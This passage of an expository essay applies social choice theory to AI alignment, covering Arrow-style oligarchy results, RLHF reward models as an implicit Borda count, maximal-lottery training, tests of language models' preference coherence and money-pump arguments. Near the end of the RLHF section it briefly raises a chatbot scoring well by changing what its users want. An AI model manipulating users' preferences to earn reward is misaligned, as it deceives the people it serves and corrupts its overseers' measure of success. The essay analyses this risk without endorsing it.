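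Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, studied the change that Eckersley's proposal needs. He kept transitivity in full, allowed gaps, and again found exactly one oligarchy. If two of its members disagree about a pair of options, the collective ranking must leave that pair unranked. (In Gibbard's version the pair counts as equally good.)

Weymark's proof shows where the vetoes come from. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking always follows its unanimous preference.

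1. All the voters together are decisive, by Weak Pareto, so there is a smallest decisive group. Suppose it has at least two members, one of whom is Ann.
2. Ann prefers X to Y, and everyone else prefers Y to X. Assume that the collective ranking makes Y at least as good as X.
3. Add an option W. Ann's ranking is X, W, Y. The rest of her group have Y, X, W, and everyone outside it has W, Y, X. By Independence, W makes no difference to the collective order of X and Y.
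4. Ann's whole group prefers X to W, so X is better than W. Since Y is at least as good as X, Y is also better than W, by transitivity.
5. But only Ann's colleagues in the group prefer Y to W. Under these conditions, a group that prevails against everyone else on one pair prevails on every pair. Ann's colleagues are therefore decisive without her, so the original group was not the smallest.

The assumption in step 2 must be false, so Ann can always stop Y from being ranked at least as good as X. If the ranking has to be complete, X must then be ranked better than Y, even though only Ann prefers it. By the principle in step 5, her preference decides the ranking of every pair, so she is a dictator, as Arrow's theorem implies. If the ranking may have gaps, X and Y can be incomparable, and Ann has only a veto.

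If the rule must also treat all voters alike, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. Weymark showed that, under a slightly stronger Pareto condition, the only remaining rule is unanimity, which ranks one option as at least as good as another exactly when every voter does.

Requiring unanimity removes the cycle in the table, but it also leaves A, B and C unranked. The second group blocks A over B, the third blocks B over C, and the first blocks C over A, though a single dissenter would be enough to block each one. If there were a fourth option, D, that every voter ranked just below B, the rule could at least reject D.

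A smaller oligarchy would settle more comparisons. If it consisted of only the first two groups, B would be better than C, because both groups think so, but the third group's opinion would not count. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a ranking with few gaps.

These results assume that each voter has a complete ranking, but a criterion such as fairness may not rank every pair of options. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) allowed gaps in both the individual and collective rankings and found that classical impossibility results such as Arrow's still hold.

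When the voters are criteria, the unanimity rule is Pareto dominance, which ranked only one pair of hospital plans. Adding criteria usually leaves more pairs unranked. Three criteria that ranked options independently and at random would order one pair in four the same way, while ten would do so for one pair in 512.

The earlier partial order, based on a range of weightings, could rank pairs that Pareto dominance leaves unranked, because weights compare one criterion's scale with another's. For example, it could rank Central against Regional once Central gained three points of length. So a designer who wants a partial order to go beyond Pareto dominance while keeping Weymark's other conditions also needs a common scale. But a range of exchange rates between criteria is enough, and it is easier to defend than a single rate.

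### Restricting which rankings can occur

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give up Unrestricted Domain. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. People who care only about how much a project should cost, for example, may have single-peaked preferences about its budget.

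Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three rankings in the table are not single-peaked. Single-peaked rankings of three options allow the options to be placed on a line so that the middle one is nobody's last choice, but A, B and C are each last for one group. If the third group ranked them C, B, A instead, B could go in the middle, and the majority would rank the options B, C, A.

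The hospital plans pass the test when ordered by how widely they spread care (Renovation, Central, Split, Regional). Length of life is highest at Central and falls on either side, while quality and fairness are highest at Regional and do not rise as we move away from it. Central and Renovation tie on quality, but the authority can break the tie in Central's favour. If each criterion has one vote, the majority ranking is Regional, Split, Central, Renovation.

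That ranking is consistent but may not be good. Majority voting ignores the size of each difference, so Regional would still beat Central by two votes to one even if Central saved ten times as many years of life.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real criteria have a helpful structure. They used results for GPT-4-generation language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated each performance measure as a voter. On the formal logic questions, three models formed the same cycle as A, B and C in the table. Accuracy ranked them GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. Speed ranked them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and shortness of output ranked them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

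They then checked for three kinds of structure, each of which rules out cycles (the first two only when the number of measures is odd):

- Single-peakedness, as Black defined it.
- Group separability: any set of three or more models divides into two groups, and every measure puts one group entirely above the other, though the measures may disagree about which group is higher.
- Distance restriction: any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

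The researchers tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the three conditions held in all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a transitive ranking in about 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. When they used exactly three measures, the result depended heavily on which three they chose.

| Measures used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority ranking |
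|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The conditions hold most often where the measures hardly conflict, so these figures are less encouraging than they look. Four of the six available measures are slightly different ways of counting correct answers. In the second row, two nearly identical accuracy measures can outvote the efficiency measure, so the result depends almost entirely on accuracy.

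The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the same effect. Zelig, a member of a committee of three, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. He is therefore always in the majority, and counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he has no influence. Two measures of accuracy that always agreed would likewise both be dictators. The measures differ most in the last row, which is closest to the hospital's problem. Nearly one case in five in that row had no transitive majority ranking.

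Data from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning datasets, had less structure, and only four of the 80 datasets examined met any of the three conditions. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, for a transitive majority ranking, and 40 of the 80 datasets still had one. In another 21, one model beat every other model even though the full ranking was not transitive.

For the remaining 19, the researchers suggest a shortlist: the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group. This left fewer candidates in 18 of the 19 cases. A user can then choose from the list by the measure that matters most for the application. This would not help with the three rankings in the table, because the shortlist would contain A, B and C.

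The designer of a benchmark can run these checks on scores that already exist, but a health authority that adopts majority voting among criteria for future decisions has to predict that its forecasts will keep the right structure. In the hospital example, that structure would be lost if new forecasts put Split last on quality and first on fairness. Central would then beat Split, Split would beat Regional, and Regional would beat Central.

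## Can a system learn its way past the theorems from human choices?

As Eckersley pointed out, the theorems still apply to a system that learns its objective from people's choices if it learns a complete ranking. The usual way of training chatbots produces a complete ranking, and it also applies a voting rule that few developers chose on purpose.

### From choices to scores

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form.

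1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person (an annotator) picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these picks.
3. They then train the language model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

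The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If u(A) is the score of answer A, the probability that someone picks A over B is

P(A over B) = e<sup>u(A)</sup> / (e<sup>u(A)</sup> + e<sup>u(B)</sup>).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of one predicts that 73% of people pick the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two predicts 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' picks most probable. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single true set of scores, even when two groups of annotators want different things.

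The model gives every answer a number, so it produces a complete ranking whatever the annotators chose. If annotators find two answers incomparable and pick between them at random, the model learns to score them as equally good.

Suppose annotators compare the four populations in the cycle, P, Q, R and S, and always choose in line with Arrhenius's four conditions: Q over P, R over Q, S over R, and P over S. They split evenly on the other two pairs. Each population wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all four the same score. This means 2,000 people at welfare 3 score no higher than 2,000 people at welfare 2, although every annotator chose the first. The equal scores avoid the contradiction by violating Egalitarian Dominance, perhaps the hardest of the four conditions to reject, without anyone having decided to give it up.

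### A hidden Borda count

Annotators can cause similar trouble even when, unlike those in that example, they are consistent. The majority preferences of the 40/35/25 voters from the discussion of Arrow's theorem form a cycle. If these voters compare every pair of answers equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, so its win rates sum to 1.05. The sum is 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C, so the model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

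| Comparison | Actual share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low, because a set of scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. The model's ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks answers by Borda count, their average win rate, if data are unlimited, every pair is equally common and the model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the win rates put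 the answers in the same order.

The third step can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>βu</sup>, where u is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. B scores only 0.067 higher than A, but when β is 50, training multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 29.

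The Borda count violates Independence, which matters for chatbots because language models produce many near-duplicate answers. Suppose the data also include a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as A. A's win rates are now 50%, 65% and 40%, which sum to 1.55, while B's sum to only 1.45 because it loses to both A and the paraphrase. A overtakes B although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to define "close".

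Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less. Suppose that reading about them lowers utility by one point for 80% of users and raises it by fifty points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grants gives much higher average utility, but the comparisons show only that 80% of users would rather not read about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Learning from choices therefore does not supply the common scale that a designer needs to escape Arrow's theorem.

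They propose learning a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model that ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

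### Choosing the voting rule openly

If training is a vote, developers could at least choose the voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose that a jury rank the answers to each prompt and that a stated rule combine the rankings before the reward model trains on them. This keeps a complete ranking and avoids a dictator, and they expect developers to weaken Independence instead. The choice of rule can change which option wins. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count ranks C first, instant runoff A, and ranked pairs B.

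A good rule may also fail once a model has to generalise. A reward model must score answers that no annotator has seen, so it scores them by their features, and changing the weight of one feature changes many scores. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when a reward model adds up weighted features, Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This violates even Weak Pareto, which the Borda count satisfies when scores are unrestricted.

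The proof's example is easier to follow with invented labels, so suppose answers vary in detail and warmth. A majority of annotators like detail and like warmth much more, while the rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Of two nearly identical answers, the second has slightly less detail and very slightly more warmth. Everyone prefers the second, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it has less detail. The other answers in the data differ mainly in detail, and the model can fit those comparisons best by giving detail a positive weight and warmth almost none. It therefore scores the first answer higher.

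Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this. It uses the Copeland score, which gives each answer a point for every rival that a majority likes less. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring answer that some set of feature weights could put there, without ever reversing a unanimous preference. The rule therefore satisfies Pareto, and it reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and the features allow it. It gives up separability, which roughly means that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, the combined group should produce it too. It also needs a tie-break in the 40/35/25 case, since A, B and C each beat one rival. The researchers present their results as theory and did not set out to outperform existing training. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), offers a practical algorithm that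 handles cycles. It still sometimes violates Pareto and majority preferences, but less often than Bradley–Terry does.

### Giving up the single ranking

Other methods learn a probability of giving each answer instead of a ranking. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that does at least as well, on average, as any other set when the population compares an answer drawn from each. If one answer beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the lottery always picks it. For the 40/35/25 voters, it picks A 50% of the time, C 30%, and B, which the reward model scores highest, only 20%.

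*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates these lotteries. Nash learning compares answers from different versions of a language model, without scoring them, and uses a model of people's preferences to predict which answers they would choose. It trains towards a version that no other version can beat on average.

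Nash learning also handles the missing information about how much people care better than RLHF does. A method's distortion is the best available average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee. Its distortion is at most about η/2 when η is large, where η measures how reliably people pick the answer they like more and welfare is on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Halpern and colleagues, RLHF without the penalty for drifting has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η². Distortion grows with reliability because people who almost always pick the answer they like more do so whether they care a little or a lot.

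Asking each annotator for more comparisons can recover some of this information. If each annotator makes only one, the data can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one divided between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions.

If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning can end up always giving that answer, so they don't represent minorities in proportion to their size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead require the chance of each answer to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Picking a random person's first choice would do this exactly, but pairwise comparisons do not always reveal how many people rank each answer first. Their method works out which shares are consistent with the data and uses them to set the probabilities.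 In the 40/35/25 case, the data are enough to determine the shares. At most 40% can rank A first, because only 40% prefer it to C, and the same reasoning limits B to 35% and C to 25%. These limits sum to 100%, so they must be the actual shares.

| Method | Chances of A, B, C | Always picks an answer that beats every rival | More support never hurts an answer | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
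| RLHF, with no penalty for drifting | 0%, 100%, 0% | No | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | 50%, 20%, 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Random person's first choice | 40%, 35%, 25% | No | Yes | Yes |

Kim and colleagues' method has the last two properties but not the first, although developers can adjust it to favour majority winners if they accept less proportionality.

A lottery suits a chatbot that millions of people ask about a contested topic, since different users can receive different answers. But it does not avoid the population theorems. In the cycle of four populations, each one loses unanimously to another, so whichever population the lottery picks, every annotator would have preferred another one.

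### Do trained models have complete preferences?

A reward model ranks every pair of answers, but the language model trained on it need not have preferences of that kind. To test this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They repeated each question with the options swapped, then fitted a model similar to Bradley–Terry in which each outcome's utility has an average and a spread.

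Larger models behaved more like agents with a utility function. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied exchange rates that no developer had intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States.

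This is good evidence of transitivity and much weaker evidence of completeness. The models could not reply that they had no preference, so the researchers used decisiveness as a proxy, measuring how consistently a model chose the same outcome across versions of a question. They acknowledged that decisive answers might still be arbitrary. The design also cannot distinguish a model that is indifferent between two outcomes from one that finds them incomparable or one that always replies "A", because all three would choose each outcome half the time.

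Later results strengthen this doubt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it tested on choices between portfolios, and transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1. But some models that scored high on completeness did not treat identical portfolios alike. Consistently choosing one of two identical options cannot express a preference between them, so consistent choices must sometimes come from something else, such as the order of the options. The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives.

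The preferences seem less stable when the questions vary more. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested surveys of language models' cultural values and found that the results changed considerably with the format of the questions and shifted erratically when models were prompted to adopt a particular culture's perspective. With a fixed format, the pattern from *Utility Engineering* holds up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. But it also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

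Accuracy of this kind can be high even when the choices are systematically inconsistent, because most random pairs are easy. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used a stricter test. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it usually picks X over Y and Y over Z, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, more than independent noise around any single ranking could explain. The paper concludes that several rankings together predict the choices better than one does.

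*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) suggests otherwise. It tested each model on 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and in the order of the options. Within most sets, a single ranking of moral principles described the choices, and no model's choices fit a mixture of rankings in most sets. But no model was transitive in all 12. This result may be compatible with the earlier one if a model is fairly consistent in one context but less consistent, or consistent in a different way, in another. Data pooled across contexts would then look as if they came from several rankings.

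Some systems ask a model to estimate the user's preferences instead of relying on its own. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, they should pay $100 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates often failed checks of this kind by large amounts, so no single utility function could reproduce them. A developer can still fit one, but its ranking will partly depend on which questions the developer asked.

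### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods assume that a system should learn people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue against several views, including that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that a system serving many should do the same for their combined preferences. Supporters of these views already admit that preferences conflict, change over time, can be malicious, and are hard to infer from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better inference will not solve these problems as long as designers treat preferences as basic, with nothing deeper to explain or justify them.

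This argument gets some support from research on kidney allocation, cited by Conitzer and colleagues, in which people could become indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. An annotator who has to pick a patient anyway may be forming a preference on the spot, but the reward model will treat it as one that already existed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with the system. If so, a chatbot could score well by changing what its users want, and a measure based only on satisfied preferences would not distinguish this from serving them well.

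A developer who accepts the criticism might train a system on considered principles instead of quick choices. That could remove many of the errors described above, such as the neglect of students who need grants. But the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems are considered principles too, and no transitive ranking of populations satisfies them all, no matter how a system learns the ranking.

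## What is the case for a single utility function?

A designer can accept that every complete ranking of populations violates some attractive requirement and still want a machine to have a complete ranking. Defenders of utility functions argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences may give up something it values and get nothing in return. They also argue that mild conditions on how we combine people's interests imply a weighted sum, and that the Repugnant Conclusion, which most complete rankings were designed to avoid, may be true.

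### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ranking the outcomes is not enough for decisions under risk. Suppose the health authority prefers Regional to Central and Central to Renovation. It can't work out from this ranking alone whether to choose Central or a riskier plan, which becomes Regional if the outlying districts can recruit surgeons and Renovation if they can't.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences between such gambles, which they called lotteries. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) lists their four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain, and the other two are new.

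- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X (and otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If a lottery gives outcome o<sub>1</sub> with probability p<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>2</sub> with probability p<sub>2</sub>, and so on, its expected utility is

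p<sub>1</sub>u(o<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(o<sub>2</sub>) + …

The theorem fixes u except for its zero point and its unit. We can find the utility of a middling outcome by looking for the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers equally good. Suppose the totals at weights of 50/20/30 are the authority's utilities, so that Regional has 58, Central 57 and Renovation 46. Central is as good as a gamble with about a 92% chance of Regional and an 8% chance of Renovation.

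A committee that regards every weighting from 50/20/30 to 60/20/20 as defensible has no such point of balance. It prefers Central to the gamble if the chance of Regional is below 92%. Above that, it cannot rank Central against the gamble, even when Regional is certain, so no single number describes how good it thinks Central is.

The theorem therefore assumes completeness rather than deriving it. The economist Robert Aumann, who studied utility theory without completeness in 1962, thought it was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Agents who violate it can still reason about risk in an orderly way. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) uses a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley that represents such an agent by a set of probability and utility functions instead of a single pair. The committee with its range of weightings is a simple case because it has one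 set of forecasts and many utility functions.

Writers on AI safety have often claimed more for the theorem. According to Thornley, they have cited "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years as proof that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. They argue that very capable systems would avoid such strategies and will therefore maximize expected utility.

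Thornley checked the theorems that these writers cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A defender of completeness therefore needs a separate argument for it.

### Money pumps

The usual argument is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited by a money pump. This is a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which trades would be offered.

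Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an academic whose preferences run in a circle. He has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He would rather still be an associate professor at $5,500, which is more prestigious for slightly less money, but he prefers the full professorship to that for the same reason. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 and hand back the original offer. (An academic with foresight would refuse some of these trades, but Gustafsson constructs other series that work even against people who plan ahead.)

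Gaps in preferences seem to allow something similar. Central+ is Central with one extra point for length of life, and the committee cannot rank either of them against Regional.

1. The committee has Central+ and swaps it for Regional. It has no preference between the two, so nothing seems wrong with this.
2. It then swaps Regional for Central. It has no preference between these either.
3. It now has Central, although it could have kept Central+, which is better.

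Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997. It is weak because the committee does not have to make either swap. The committee could stop at Regional, in which case the would-be exploiter would have made an ordinary exchange and gained nothing.

Gustafsson argues that the committee should refuse the first swap. The swap can lead to Regional, which is not better than Central+, or to Central, which is worse. It therefore carries a risk and has no possible benefit, so a cautious committee would keep Central+ and avoid the pump.

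But he shows that this caution can also be exploited. His second pump adds two plans. Central− scores one point lower than Central on length, and Regional− scores one point lower than Regional on fairness. All three versions of Central are incomparable with both versions of Regional. The committee has Central+ and knows it will receive up to four offers, which end once it accepts one.

| Offer | If the committee accepts | If it refuses |
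|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets Central | It goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets Central− | It goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets Regional | It goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets Regional− | It keeps Central+ |

The committee plans by working backwards from the last offer.

- At offer 4 it would choose between Regional− and Central+. It cannot rank them, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3 it would accept Regional. Refusing could lead to Regional−, which is worse, and could not lead to anything better than Regional.
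- At offer 2 it would choose between Central− and going on to accept Regional. It cannot rank these, so again it might choose either.
- At offer 1 it therefore accepts Central. Refusing could lead to Central−, which is worse, and could not lead to anything better than Central.

The committee ends up with Central, although it could have kept Central+ by refusing every offer. This time its caution requires it to accept the bad trade, so an exploiter can rely on this outcome.

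### A rule about options already turned down

Both money-pump arguments rely on the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. Thornley rejects it for agents with incomplete preferences and proposes a rule that they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down.

This stops the first money pump, because a committee that has given up Central+ for Regional will not then swap Regional for Central. It also stops the series of four offers.

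1. If the committee refuses Central at offer 1, the rule forbids it to accept Central− at offer 2.
2. At offer 3 it can accept Regional or continue. If it continues, it has turned down Regional, so it cannot accept Regional− and keeps Central+.
3. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to either Regional or Central+. Neither is worse than Central, and Central+ is better, so the committee refuses.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later options and choices. Suppose the rule forbids Y because the agent turned down X, which it prefers to Y, and the only other option is Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both remaining options are worse than X, so an agent with foresight would have taken X when it could.

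Some rules for acting on incomplete preferences do leave an agent with a worse option than it could have had. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why not subagents* that any agent that avoids such losses must behave like a utility maximizer. Thornley replied that they had considered only one rule, under which an agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below the current one. Suppose a committee with Central can swap it for Regional, and can then swap Regional for Central+, which is better than Central. Under that rule, the committee considers each trade separately. It refuses the first swap because Regional scores lower on some weightings, so it never reaches Central+.

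Petersen's version of the rule compares whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and rejects any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proved that an agent using this rule never follows a plan that is worse than another available one, whether the outcomes are certain or depend on chance. The proof doesn't require full transitivity, only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference.

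So agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps. That also weakens the case for the other axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

The philosopher Adam Bales goes further. According to a summary by Harris, he denies that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of systems that do maximize it. The last point matters to designers because they could prove that a machine has a utility function and still not know which one.

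### The cost of depending on history

The rule makes choices depend on the past. Suppose two committees with the same forecasts and the same views must each choose between Regional and Central. One gave up Central+ last month, so it has to choose Regional. The other never had that option and may choose either.

Gustafsson denies that the first committee has to choose Regional. It can no longer have Central+, so the loss of Central+ gives it no reason to avoid Central. If it has no preference between Regional and Central, he finds it hard to see what would be irrational about choosing Central. On his view the committee may choose either, and his second pump requires only that it may choose Central.

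One reply is that the committee cares about its history, so "Central after giving up Central+" is a different and worse outcome than Central. Gustafsson answers that if we can draw such distinctions without limit, the axioms will not rule out any behaviour as irrational. He allows a distinction only when it is rational to care about it, and he thinks it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake.

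Thornley's rule does not depend on that reply, however. It uses past choices to decide between options that the committee cannot rank, without implying that the past makes any outcome worse. The committee does not prefer Central to Regional, so by its own standards it loses nothing by following the rule, and it avoids a sequence of choices that it would regret. Gustafsson may be right that the final swap would not be irrational by itself. But a designer only needs to know that a system can avoid the bad sequence, which it can do by following a simple rule.

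The practical problems are more serious. A hospital system would have to keep a record of the options it had turned down, and an auditor who saw only the current options could not tell whether it had followed the rule. Someone would also have to decide which choices belong to the same series. If the system turned down a treatment for one patient last year, it is unclear whether that should affect what it recommends for another patient today. A system with complete preferences avoids these problems because it can make each choice without considering the options it turned down before.

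The rule may also fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences that it was meant to preserve. Once the committee has given up Central+ for Regional, it behaves as if it preferred Regional to Central. A commenter on Petersen's article argued that the agent in effect picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete.

Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will stop there, but this does not show that it preferred the hay all along, because it could have gone to the water instead.

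He also proved limits on how far the process can go when the agent encounters options it did not foresee. Suppose the options fall into n groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many choices it faces, there will always be at least n options it can freely choose between. The versions of Central form one such group and the versions of Regional another, so the committee can always choose freely between the best version of each.

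That answers the money-pump argument, which concerns only whether the agent loses something for nothing. It may not satisfy a designer who wanted the gaps for another reason, such as keeping a system from pursuing one outcome against its operators' wishes, because that depends on how the system behaves after it has picked a plan.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument from aggregation begins with many people, not one agent. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that three conditions are enough to make society's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

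- each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- society's preferences satisfy them too;
- if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (this is Pareto indifference).

If society must also prefer a lottery whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive.

1. By Pareto indifference, society's utility for a lottery depends only on how much expected utility each person gets from it.
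2. Toss a fair coin to decide between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is now halfway between what the two lotteries would give them. Society also uses expected utility, so its utility is halfway too. The same holds for a coin with any other odds.
3. The only rules that always turn a halfway point into a halfway point, and do the same for other odds, are weighted sums (perhaps with a constant added).

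This result is strong because none of its conditions involves adding anything up. It is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it applies to one fixed combination of preferences at a time, and the weights may differ between combinations. It also does not specify what the weights should be.

The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second condition in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a treatment, there is enough for one of them, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without. With equal weights, giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both have a total utility of 1. Harsanyi's society must be indifferent between these, but many people would prefer the coin because it gives Ben a chance. If society is indifferent between treating Ann and treating Ben, preferring the coin violates Independence. A defender can count fair treatment as part of the outcome, though this again raises the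 question of how finely we may divide outcomes.

Harsanyi's theorem does not help with the cycle of four populations, because it assumes a fixed group of people. When the number of people stays the same, total and average welfare always give the same ranking, so Harsanyi's conditions cannot decide between them when the number changes.

### Aggregation without completeness

Even for a fixed group, Harsanyi's theorem gives no independent support for a single utility function, because it assumes that society's preferences are complete. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops this assumption for both individuals and society, so each individual, and society as a whole, has a set of utility functions instead of one. Under Pareto indifference, society's preferences correspond to a set of aggregation rules that are utilitarian in a generalized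 sense, and a stronger Pareto condition narrows the set.

In the simplest case, each person still has complete preferences and only society's have gaps. If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, each of society's utility functions must then give them the same value. Harsanyi's reasoning applies to each function separately, so each is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Society prefers one lottery to another only if all the weighted sums agree.

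Suppose Ben is much worse off than Ann, and people accept any weighting from equal weight for both to triple weight for Ben. A policy raises Ann's utility by 10 units and lowers Ben's by 4. This is a gain of 6 with equal weights but a loss of 2 with triple weight on Ben, so society cannot rank the policy against doing nothing. If Ann gained 15 units instead, the policy would be better than doing nothing under every accepted weighting, by between 3 and 11 units.

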